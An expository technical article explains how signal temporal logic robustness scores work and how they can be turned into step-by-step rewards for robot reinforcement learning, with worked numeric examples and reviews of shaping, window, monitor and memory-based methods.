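# Signal temporal logic robustness as a reward for robot learning and continuous control

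## How a formula scores a trajectory

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot, the speed of a car or the voltage in a circuit. For example, STL can express "Reach the goal within ten seconds and always stay a metre from the obstacle" as a short formula. Fixed rules compute a single number, the robustness score, from the formula and a recorded trajectory. The score is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it does not, and its size measures by how much. Reinforcement learning trains a machine using a numerical reward for good behaviour, and a growing body of research uses the robustness score as that reward.

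In reinforcement learning, an agent, here usually the controller of a robot or vehicle, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state (positions, speeds, sensor readings), picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all random outcomes. Standard algorithms also assume the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) explain in *Reward Machines for Signal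 Temporal Logic* that a policy that looks only at the current state is then good enough. Robustness breaks this assumption because it depends on the whole trajectory, a problem covered in a later section.

Engineers usually write a reward by hand. They might give points for progress towards the goal, subtract a penalty for collisions and a smaller one for jerky steering, and then adjust the weights over many rounds until the behaviour looks right. The task is hard to work out from the resulting sum, and a high total does not prove that the robot did it, because enough progress points can outweigh a collision. With a formula, the engineer starts by writing down what counts as success. Anyone can check a trajectory against that statement, and a fixed rule turns it into a reward.

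Bozkurt and colleagues add a more practical reason. Existing methods that compute a controller from an STL formula by optimization need an accurate model of the system, which is unavailable for many modern systems. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a model because it learns from trials. Its reward could be just true or false, but this would work poorly because an agent that has never succeeded would receive the same "false" for a near miss as for driving off in the wrong direction. Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, therefore regard robustness as a general form of reward shaping, which means adding guidance to a reward so that the agent can tell when it is getting closer to success.

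### The language

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 with analog circuits in mind. Engineers who design these circuits simulate them at length and then have to decide, often with ad hoc scripts, whether the simulated voltages behaved properly. Logics for reasoning about events in time already existed, but they used propositions that are simply true or false at each moment. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) describes STL as extending the best-known of these, linear temporal logic, by making time continuous and adding inequalities on real numbers.

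Such an inequality is a predicate. It has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and h is any function that turns a state into a number. The value h(x) is the predicate's margin. For "the speed is at most 20", h(x) is 20 minus the speed, so a car doing 17 has a margin of 3 and a car doing 25 has a margin of −5. Formulas grow out of predicates by this grammar:

φ ::= true | h(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

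The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, read "φ₁ until φ₂", requires φ₂ to hold at some moment between a and b time units from now, and φ₁ to hold up to that moment. The other operators are defined from these. "Or" is φ₁ ∨ φ₂ = ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂). "Eventually" is F[a,b] φ = true U[a,b] φ, which requires φ to hold at some moment of the interval. "Always" is G[a,b] φ = ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, which requires φ to hold at every moment of the interval.

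The intervals count from the moment at which one evaluates the operator, and this is what gives nested formulas their reach. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, open with a typical requirement. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, x must within 600 time units drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300. In STL:

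G( |x| < 6 ∧ ( trigger rises → F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1 ) )

The arrow means "implies". Checking one rise of the trigger may require waiting 600 + 300 = 900 time units, because the upper ends of the intervals add up when operators are nested. The length of trajectory needed to decide a formula is called its horizon.

A learning agent's trajectory is recorded as a list of steps rather than a continuous curve, so the formula's intervals usually count steps. The record is also finite, and Bartocci and colleagues adopt the common convention for finite records, in which "eventually" fails if the condition has not come true by the end, and "always" holds if the condition has not been violated by then.

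### From a verdict to a score

A yes-or-no verdict leaves out how narrowly a signal passes or fails, which matters in a physical system. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals under the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". Both signals pass, but one passes so narrowly that a little bounded noise is enough to make it fail. They worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and gave it a score that distinguishes the two cases. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, extended the idea to STL in a form that most later work has kept.

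The robustness score ρ requires only one change to the ordinary true/false meaning of a formula. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "and" is the minimum of two values, "or" is the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. "Eventually" is an "or" over the moments in its interval, so it is a maximum over time, and "always" is an "and" over the moments in its interval, so it is a minimum over time. These rules are applied recursively down to the predicates, which have the form h(x) ≥ 0 and whose truth value is the sign of h(x). The robustness score uses h(x) itself instead of its sign and keeps all the other rules.

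| Formula | True at time t when | Score ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both hold at t | min of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one holds at t | max of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some t′ in [t+a, t+b] | max of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every t′ in [t+a, t+b] | min of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
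| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some t′ in [t+a, t+b], and φ₁ holds from t until t′ | max over those t′ of: the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, ·) between t and t′ |

The score of a trajectory is its score at time 0. To score "φ₁ until φ₂", take the smaller of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s lowest score on the way to t′, for each candidate time t′. The largest of these values is the score of the formula. Published definitions differ on whether φ₁ must also hold at t′ itself, which can matter when the trajectory switches abruptly from satisfying φ₁ to satisfying φ₂.

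Scoring a trajectory takes little computation. A program starts with the predicates and works up through the formula, scoring every subformula at every time step. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the work grows in proportion to the length of the trajectory, no faster than for checking whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the computation on graphics processors by handling all time steps at once instead of one after another.

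Engineers used the score for monitoring and falsification before researchers used it for learning. In monitoring, a falling score can warn of a violation before it happens. In falsification, an automated search for faults, a tool runs a simulator repeatedly and varies the inputs to lower the score. If the score drops below zero, the tool has found an input on which the design fails. Reinforcement learning uses the same score but searches for behavior that raises it.

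### Five steps worked through

Take a robot on a flat floor, with all distances in metres. The goal is a disc, and the goal margin is the robot's depth inside the disc, or minus its distance from the disc while it is still outside. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1, and the obstacle margin is the distance to its edge, negative inside. The requirement is "within the episode reach the goal, and always keep clear of the obstacle":

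F[0,4](goal margin ≥ 0) ∧ G[0,4](obstacle margin ≥ 0)

The two halves joined by "and" are the conjuncts of the formula. Suppose the robot records these margins:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal margin | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Obstacle margin | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.3, from step 4. "Always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.1, from step 2. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two, so the trajectory scores 0.1. The robot completed the task with a margin of ten centimetres, set by its closest pass to the obstacle.

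If the robot instead cuts the corner, the obstacle margin at step 2 becomes −0.2 and every other value stays the same. "Always" drops to −0.2, "eventually" is still 0.3, and the score is the smaller of the two, −0.2. The robot reached its goal but went twenty centimetres into the obstacle, so the trajectory fails the formula. A larger margin at the goal could offset the collision in a weighted sum, but it can't here.

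If the deadline is step 2, the first conjunct becomes F[0,2]. The best goal margin up to then is −1, so the original trajectory scores −1. If the robot has to reach the goal and still be there one step later, the first conjunct becomes F[0,3] G[0,1](goal margin ≥ 0). The inner "always" takes the smaller goal margin of each neighbouring pair, which gives −3, −2, −1 and 0.2 at steps 0 to 3, and "eventually" picks the largest, 0.2. "Until" suits a task in which the obstacle stops mattering after the robot arrives. The formula "keep clear until at the goal" also scores 0.1 on the original trajectory. If the robot instead brushes into the obstacle at step 4, with a margin of −0.5, the formula that uses "always" for the obstacle scores −0.5, but the "until" formula still scores 0.1 because the robot reached the goal at step 3.

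The score does not measure how close the robot came to missing a deadline. "Eventually" would still give 0.3 if the robot had reached that depth at step 1. Donzé and Maler show three signals that earn equal scores even though one is positive for most of the interval, one has only a brief spike, and one rises just before time runs out. They defined a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. Work on rewards mostly uses the spatial score, and "robustness" here always means that score.

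### Soundness

A positive score means the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates the formula. This property, called soundness, holds because minimum, maximum and change of sign act on the signs of their inputs as "and", "or" and "not" act on truth values. An engineer who trains an agent on the score can therefore use the same number to tell whether the agent succeeded. Many of the smoothed scores in a later section lack this property.

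The sign of the score may not show whether a trajectory satisfies the formula when the score is exactly zero. Donzé and Maler count zero as positive, and Varnai and Dimarogonas define soundness as a score of at least zero if and only if the trajectory satisfies the formula. This works for formulas without "not". But when a margin is exactly 0, the predicate h(x) ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, yet both score 0. Fainekos and Pappas more carefully state that a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation, while a score of zero implies neither. Recent work on learning, such as *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), guarantees only that a positive score implies satisfaction. In practice, a continuous margin is rarely exactly zero, so this ambiguity has little effect.

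### The score as a tolerated disturbance

A score of size r keeps its sign under any disturbance that shifts each margin by less than r, a result Donzé and Maler state as a theorem. It holds because if every input to a minimum or maximum moves by less than some amount, the result does too, and negating a value doesn't change how far it moves. In the five-step table, the score of 0.1 therefore stays positive if every margin shifts by less than 0.1, in any direction and at every step.

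An engineer, though, worries about disturbances to the robot rather than to its margins. Suppose each margin is a signed distance, meaning the distance from the state to the edge of the region where the predicate holds, positive inside the region and negative outside. Moving the robot by ten centimetres then changes each margin by at most ten centimetres. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) proves that, with such margins, the score of a whole formula changes by no more than the largest shift of the trajectory at any time. Fainekos and Pappas picture a tube around the trajectory, with the absolute value of the score as its radius. Every trajectory inside the tube gets the same verdict. The margins in the example are signed distances, so any path that stays within ten centimetres of the recorded one also does the task, and any path that stays within twenty centimetres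 of the corner-cutting one also fails.

*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2021) gives a fuller example. A hospital robot has to make a delivery in region A and then one in region B, each within a time window, while avoiding two regions where people may be. Of the six paths scored, one that enters a forbidden region gets −0.15, one that passes just outside the same region gets 0.01, and the other four get 0.25. A true-or-false checker would pass all but the first, even though a sensor error of a couple of hundredths could turn the 0.01 path into a failure.

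The tube reading fails when a margin overstates the distance. Suppose the engineer, for convenience, writes the obstacle margin as the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. At step 2 the robot is 1.1 m from the centre, so the margin is 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, and this becomes the trajectory's score. The sign is still right, but a shift of 15 cm towards the obstacle puts the robot inside it, even though the tube reading of the score would allow 21 cm. For the tube reading to hold, a margin must never be larger in magnitude than the signed distance.

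A score can still guarantee a safe distance when the margins are not themselves distances. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, prove that if no margin changes more than L times as fast as the state, then neither does the score. A trajectory with a positive score r therefore still satisfies the formula after any shift of the state smaller than r/L. Within five metres of the obstacle's centre, the squared distance changes at most ten times as fast as the position, so the score of 0.21 guarantees 0.21/10, or about two centimetres. This is conservative, since the robot actually has ten centimetres of clearance. Margins in other units, such as degrees or metres per second, raise further problems, discussed later.

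Even with proper signed distances, the score is a lower bound on the true tolerance. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that stays at 0 and require it, at every moment, to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by nearly 2 and still satisfy the formula. But each range alone leaves a margin of 1, and "or" takes the larger margin, so the score is 1. In a more extreme example, they require the signal to be at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. No signal can violate this formula, yet the constant signal 0 scores 0. The score can fall below the true tolerance when a formula contains "or", "eventually" or "until". For a satisfied formula that combines predicates using only "and" and "always", the two are equal.

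The tube covers any path that stays close to the recorded one, whatever the reason for the deviation, but a disturbance that pushes the robot at every step can carry it outside the tube. The five-step trajectory tolerates a displacement of ten centimetres. If the robot slips sideways by six centimetres per step and nothing corrects it, it is twelve centimetres off by step 2, and it is inside the obstacle if the slip is in that direction. How far the pushes accumulate depends on the dynamics and on how well the controller corrects for them, and the score includes neither. Das and colleagues therefore compute a separate quantity called resilience, which is the largest bound on the disturbance under which every trajectory the system can produce from a given starting state still satisfies the formula.

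## From one score per trajectory to a reward at every step

Robustness is a single number for a whole trajectory, while standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a sum of rewards, one for each step. For "eventually reach the goal", an engineer who trains on robustness wants the policy with the highest average value of

max(m₀, m₁, …, m_T)

where m_t is the goal margin at step t. This maximum is not a sum of step rewards. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, add that the score of a formula with horizon T is undefined until T steps have passed, so the agent gets no immediate reward after an action. The engineer therefore has to decide what to pay the agent and when, and two payment rules that look almost the same can have different best policies.

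In the five-step example the goal margins were −3, −2, −1, 0.2 and 0.3, so "eventually" scores 0.3. Four payment rules, explained below, pay the robot as follows for this one trajectory:

| Payment rule | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score, once at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The best margin so far, at every step | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −5.5 |
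| The increase in the best margin so far | – | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| The same, with a potential of zero at the end | – | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

### One payment at the end

The simplest rule gives zero reward before the last step T and the robustness score ρ at step T, so the discounted return is γᵀρ. If every episode has the same length, γᵀ is constant, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected robustness.

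If episodes vary in length, discounting distorts this objective. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0.3 is discounted to about 0.18 after 50 steps and 0.04 after 200, so the agent may settle for a lower score that comes sooner. Discounting also brings negative scores closer to zero, so an agent that is going to fail gets a higher return by prolonging the episode.

The bigger difficulty is credit assignment, working out which actions led to the reward. A robot that drives well for 480 steps and then clips an obstacle receives one negative number for the whole run. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that such a reward applies equally to every state in the episode, good or bad. The algorithm can still find the bad action by comparing many episodes, but it needs more of them as episodes get longer. Strong discounting makes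 this worse. At γ = 0.95, which Balakrishnan and Deshmukh used in both of their experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6 percent of its size.

### Paying for progress

An obvious remedy is to reward the robot at every step with the running score, which here is the best margin so far. The robot gets feedback immediately, but its successful run earns a total of −5.5. A run that quickly gets within ten centimetres of the goal and stops there, with margins −3, −1.5, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, earns −5.1 even though it fails. If driving off the edge of the floor ends the episode, a robot that does so right after step 1 earns −3 − 2 = −5, the highest total of the three. When most rewards are negative, a robot can raise its total by ending the episode early.

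Adding a constant to every reward removes that incentive. With 3 added per step, the full run earns 9.5 and the run off the edge earns 1. The failed run that stops short of the goal still earns more than the successful one, because both gain 15.

The rule that works pays only the change in the running score. If M_t is the running score at step t, the payment is

r_t = M_t − M_{t−1}

For "eventually", M_t is a running maximum, so the robot receives a reward only when it beats its previous best. Its rewards are 1, 1, 1.2 and 0.1, which add up to 3.3. This equals the final score minus the first, 0.3 − (−3), because the intermediate values cancel. The first margin is the same for every policy that starts from the same place, so this sum ranks those policies in the same order as their final scores. The failed run that stops ten centimetres short now gets a total of 2.9, and the run off the edge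 gets 1.

The same rule works for "always", using a running minimum, and for whole formulas. For the goal and obstacle requirements together, the running score is −3, −2, −1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the rewards add up to 3.1. Using "always" alone requires care because its rewards are all zero or negative, so an agent that can end the episode without a violation keeps its current margin and avoids further loss by doing so.

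In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) show how to turn any function of the whole reward sequence into a reward at every step. The reward is the function's value after the step minus its value before. They prove that the expected return then equals the expected value of the function, even in a random environment, provided the agent also observes whatever is needed to compute the reward (here the running score). They tested this on a simulated lunar lander in random wind, with a penalty on the highest speed during the flight, which has the form of an "always" requirement on speed. Over five training runs per setting, agents penalized for each new top speed consistently found a better trade-off between landing well and flying slowly than agents penalized for squared speed at every step.

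### Potential-based shaping

Increments are closely related to a standard way of adding guidance to a reward. Careless guidance can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case of a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because it got a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away.

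Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of guidance that avoids such results. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T moves, each potential in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, and only the two ends remain:

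F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀). The other term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The guidance then changes every policy's return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best, as *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

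Robot training uses finite episodes, in which the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and depends on where the agent ends up. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes how this can change the best policy, and the usual remedy, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move subtracts the potential added by the move before, so the potential added by the last move is never subtracted.

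The last row of the table applies this remedy, with the running score as the potential. The reward at the last step becomes 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the rewards sum to 3, as they do in every episode from this starting point, whatever the robot does. These rewards guide the robot along the way without favouring any outcome, so the task needs its own reward. If that is the final score, 0.3, the total is 3.3, the same as for the plain increments. Without discounting, then, rewarding increments amounts to giving the score once at the end and adding potential-based shaping, so it has the same best policy as giving the final score alone. The running score depends on earlier states as well as the current one, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials of this kind.

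The engineer can also use the running robustness score as a shaping potential to guide the agent towards a different objective. Suppose the task reward is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and the potential is zero at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the best policy then maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, and robustness only helps the agent find that policy.

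Discounting can make the plain increments rank runs in the wrong order. With γ = 0.9, the example run earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.972 + 0.073, about 2.94. A run with margins −3, −1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 earns 2.99 because it makes its progress sooner, although its final score is only 0.1. A reward of γM_{t+1} − M_t restores the right order for episodes of equal length, since the return is then the final score times 0.9⁴, plus 3. But a robot that stands still at a margin of −3 receives 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 at every step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common belief that a cycle earns no shaping reward, since single moves in it can earn a positive amount. The guarantee applies to the total over the episode, and over four steps the robot that stands still collects only 1.03, against 3.20 for the example run, which reaches the goal.

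Since the best policy doesn't change, any benefit must come from faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates of future reward include the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a good first guess, and how much it helps depends on the problem. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

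### Sliding windows

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh took a different route and scored short pieces of the trajectory. Their method applies to formulas of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ" with no time limit on the outer operator. They drop that operator, take a slice of the trajectory of fixed length, and pay each step t the score of the inner formula φ at t, computed from the part of the slice that follows:

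r_t = ρ(φ, t), using only the steps from t to the end of the slice

The agent must wait for the slice to fill before learning from it, but each reward reflects what happened shortly after that step rather than the outcome of the entire episode.

These rewards add up to the sum of ρ(φ, t) over time, whereas robustness is the minimum of ρ(φ, t) for "always φ" and the maximum for "eventually φ". Both formulas give the agent identical rewards, so it can't tell "be at the goal at some point" from "be at the goal all the time". When φ is "at the goal", the rewards are the goal margins, and the example run again totals −5.5, below the same two failed runs. For "always keep clear of the obstacle", the original run totals 2 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 4.6. A run that clips the obstacle by 0.2 but then moves far away, with margins 2, 0.4, −0.2, 1.5 and 2.5, gets a higher total of 6.2.

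If φ itself contains "eventually", the agent is rewarded several times for one success. For example, if φ is "at the goal within the next two steps", a single step inside the goal raises the score at that step and at the two before it, so it counts three times. Returning later counts another three times. This suits a patrol, where the robot should keep returning, but in a task that requires a single visit, it rewards the robot for lingering at the goal.

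Scoring forward in time also makes credit assignment less accurate within the slice. Suppose the action at step 2 takes the robot into the goal at step 3. This raises the reward for step 1, but the algorithm evaluates the action at step 2 using only the rewards from step 2 onwards, so the action doesn't get credit for part of what it achieved.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared their reward with conventional ones in two simulations. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The conventional reward was 1 per step while the pole stayed within 12 degrees and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Agents could exploit this by letting the cart drift slowly, since the episode ended after a fixed number of steps anyway. The formula was stricter:

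G( F(|speed| < 0.01) ∧ |angle| < 2° ∧ |position| < 0.5 )

With slices of 15 steps, the agent trained on the formula kept the pole up for longer from early in training. However, the experiment replaced the maximum and minimum of classical robustness with sums and products. The resulting score always lay between 0 and 1, so the agent was never penalized for keeping the pole up. The result supports scoring slices of a trajectory, but it provides little evidence about classical robustness as a reward.

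The second experiment did use the classical score. A simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, had to get within 5 cm of a random goal within five seconds without ever turning faster than 5 degrees per second. The conventional reward was a weighted sum of penalties on distance, tilt, turning rate and speed, with hand-tuned weights. The drone trained on the formula learned faster and reached a higher reward. But Balakrishnan and Deshmukh measured each drone by its own reward, rescaled to a common range, and did not report how often either drone satisfied the formula. The slices were also only 100 steps long, which at 200 steps per second is half a second, a tenth of the time the formula allows.

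The goal margin is 0.05 m minus the distance to the goal, so the quadrotor's rewards could hardly rise above zero and were large and negative when it was far away. If crashing had ended the episode, the quadrotor would have been in the same situation as the robot that drives off the floor. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh report no such behaviour.

### Monitors that look back

An online monitor, a program that scores a signal while it is still being recorded, can pay each reward at the end of its window. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, do this for simulated walking and hopping machines. For a formula φ with horizon h, the reward at step t is the score of the last h steps:

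r_t = ρ(φ, x_{t−h} … x_t)

An action now affects only present and later rewards, so the blurring within a slice disappears, but the repeated counting remains. Singh and Saha set out to maximize the expected robustness of the whole trajectory, whereas their algorithm adds up the window scores, which is a different objective. The difference may do little harm for their robots. Their formula for the hopper, a one-legged robot, requires it to pass a progress threshold at some point in 15 steps while keeping its height and posture within limits for 20. Good hopping means meeting such a requirement repeatedly, and a sum over windows rewards that. The difference would do more harm in a task with a single deadline, such as a delivery.

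A monitor can also compute the range of final scores still possible for an unfinished trajectory. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines this range as the robustness interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest score that any continuation could give. The monitor uses the actual margin for each step already recorded and the full range of possible margins for each step to come. It then works up through the formula as usual, applying each minimum or maximum to the lower ends and upper ends separately. For "not", it flips the signs of the two ends and swaps them.

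Suppose the goal margin in the example can lie anywhere between −10 and 1, and the obstacle margin between −1 and 10. After each step, the interval for the full formula is:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Upper end | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the upper end drops below zero, the trajectory will fail however it continues. This happens at step 2, when the robot cuts the corner. If the lower end rises above zero, success is certain. Deshmukh and colleagues used this to stop simulations as soon as the outcome was certain, which usually saved 10 to 20 percent of the simulation time. The interval is less useful as a reward because it also covers impossible continuations, such as the robot jumping several metres into the obstacle, and these keep the lower end at −1 until the last step.

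In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) avoid using the scores of long formulas as rewards, because the agent can infer little about the outcome from their values partway through an episode. They instead use short formulas as triggers in a reward machine, a small diagram of task stages that gives a fixed reward for each move from one stage to the next. A move happens when the lower end of a formula's interval rises above a threshold, or the upper end falls below one.

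In one of their tasks, an agent in a grid world had to fetch a key and open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, agents with the reward machine achieved an average reward of 0.98 over five training runs, compared with 0.20 for agents rewarded only for opening the door. On a 7 × 7 grid, both reached 0.97. Holding a key is either true or false, so the improvement came from rewarding the stages, not from the size of a robustness score.

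Their cart-pole task shows how the sign of the rewards matters. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there, without dropping the pole. The agent earned 1 per step at first, so that it had a reason not to fall, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left for good, content with 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a formula for being stuck:

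F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

The rule ends the episode once the cart has spent 300 steps in a row on the left, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000. Without it, some remained near 800. Ending the episode works as a penalty here only because every step gives a positive reward. If rewards were mostly negative, the same rule would have given the agent an incentive to get stuck.

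### Turning a maximum into a sum

Aksaray and colleagues changed the objective itself so that it becomes a sum. They start from an approximation of the maximum:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) · log(e^{βx₁} + … + e^{βxₙ})

where a larger constant β makes the approximation closer. The logarithm grows whenever its argument grows, so they leave it out and maximize the sum inside. For "eventually φ" the reward at each step is

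r_t = e^{βρ(φ, t)}

and for "always φ" it is −e^{−βρ(φ, t)}, with φ scored on the most recent steps. With β = 50, the value they used, the goal margins of 0.2 and 0.3 pay about 22,000 and 3.27 million, and the three negative margins pay practically nothing. The deepest visit decides almost everything, just as in a maximum. Converted back with the logarithm, the sum gives 0.3001, very close to the true 0.3. Repeated visits still count, but ten equally deep ones raise the converted score by only 0.046.

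Leaving out the logarithm is harmless if each policy always produces the same trajectory, but not when chance is involved, because the average of a logarithm and the logarithm of an average can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always scores 0.3 and another scores 0.4 half the time and −1 otherwise. The first averages 3.27 million in exponential rewards, and the second about 243 million. An agent that maximizes the sum picks the second, which fails half the time and has an average robustness of −0.3. For "always" the distortion is reversed, and the agent gives up a lot of margin to avoid a rare violation. Aksaray and colleagues treat the two objectives as equivalent in their proof, so their bound on how much the approximation loses may not hold for random systems, which their method was meant to handle.

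Discounting is less of a problem here than elsewhere. Training used γ = 0.9999, which barely matters over a dozen steps. At γ = 0.95, a delay of 100 steps would lower the return about as much as losing 0.1 of robustness. The sign of the reward still matters when episodes can end early. The reward for "always" is negative at every step, even when the agent does everything right, so ending early always raises the return, whereas the reward for "eventually" is always positive, so ending early lowers it.

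In practice, the size of the rewards is a problem. In Aksaray and colleagues' first test, an agent on a 6 × 6 grid had to reach a corner region within seven steps, and it did not always move as intended. The deepest cell had a margin of 1.5, which gives a reward of e⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10³². The agent, which stored its estimates in a table, could handle rewards this large, but a neural network would have great difficulty fitting them. Aksaray and colleagues also note that a larger β slows learning.

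The method found good policies in both tests. The first agent reached the corner region in all 1,000 trial runs, typically going to its deepest cell. In the second test, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid had to keep moving between two regions, visiting each within every two-step window. After 2,000 training episodes, it satisfied φ in 93.6 percent of 500 trial runs. An otherwise identical agent, whose rewards depended only on whether φ held, did so in 73.2 percent. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit that the graded score gives for near misses.

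## The memory a policy needs

Paying an agent at every step doesn't free the reward from the past. Suppose a robot moves along a line in steps of up to two metres. It must first reach region A, which is everything from x = 3 rightwards, and then region B, which is everything from x = −3 leftwards:

F(A ∧ F B)

The margin of A is x − 3 and the margin of B is −3 − x. Suppose two robots are at x = 0. The first has been to A and back, through positions 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0, and the second hasn't moved. The first should now go left to B and the second right to A, but a policy whose only input is the position gives the same output for both.

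The two robots can also receive different rewards for the same moves. Suppose both go left, to −2 and then to −4. The first robot's running score rises from −3 to −1 and then to 1, so its reward for increments is 2 for each move. The second robot's score stays at −3, so it receives no reward for either move.

Adding the running score to the observation doesn't help, because at x = 0 it is −3 for both robots. For a single "eventually" or "always" the running score was all the memory the agent needed. Here it also needs the best margin of A so far. If a_t and b_t are the two margins at step t, the updates are

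α_t = max(α_{t−1}, a_t)
M_t = max(M_{t−1}, min(α_t, b_t))

where α is the best margin of A and M the running score. At x = 0 the first robot has α = 1 and the second has α = −3. With the position and these two numbers, a policy can choose the right direction and the reward is Markovian again. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) warns against the shortcut of paying intermediate robustness scores without such memory: they make a sparse reward denser but leave it dependent on history.

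Time limits add to what the agent must know. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, give an example with two neighbouring regions, one from −2.5 to 0 and one from 0 to 2.5. The system has to visit both within every window of three steps:

G[0,10]( F[0,3](−2.5 ≤ x ≤ 0) ∧ F[0,3](0 ≤ x ≤ 2.5) )

The system is at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it must return to the left region on the next step. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it can stay where it is for now. Both histories include a visit to the left region, so the agent needs to know how long ago the visit was, not only that it happened.

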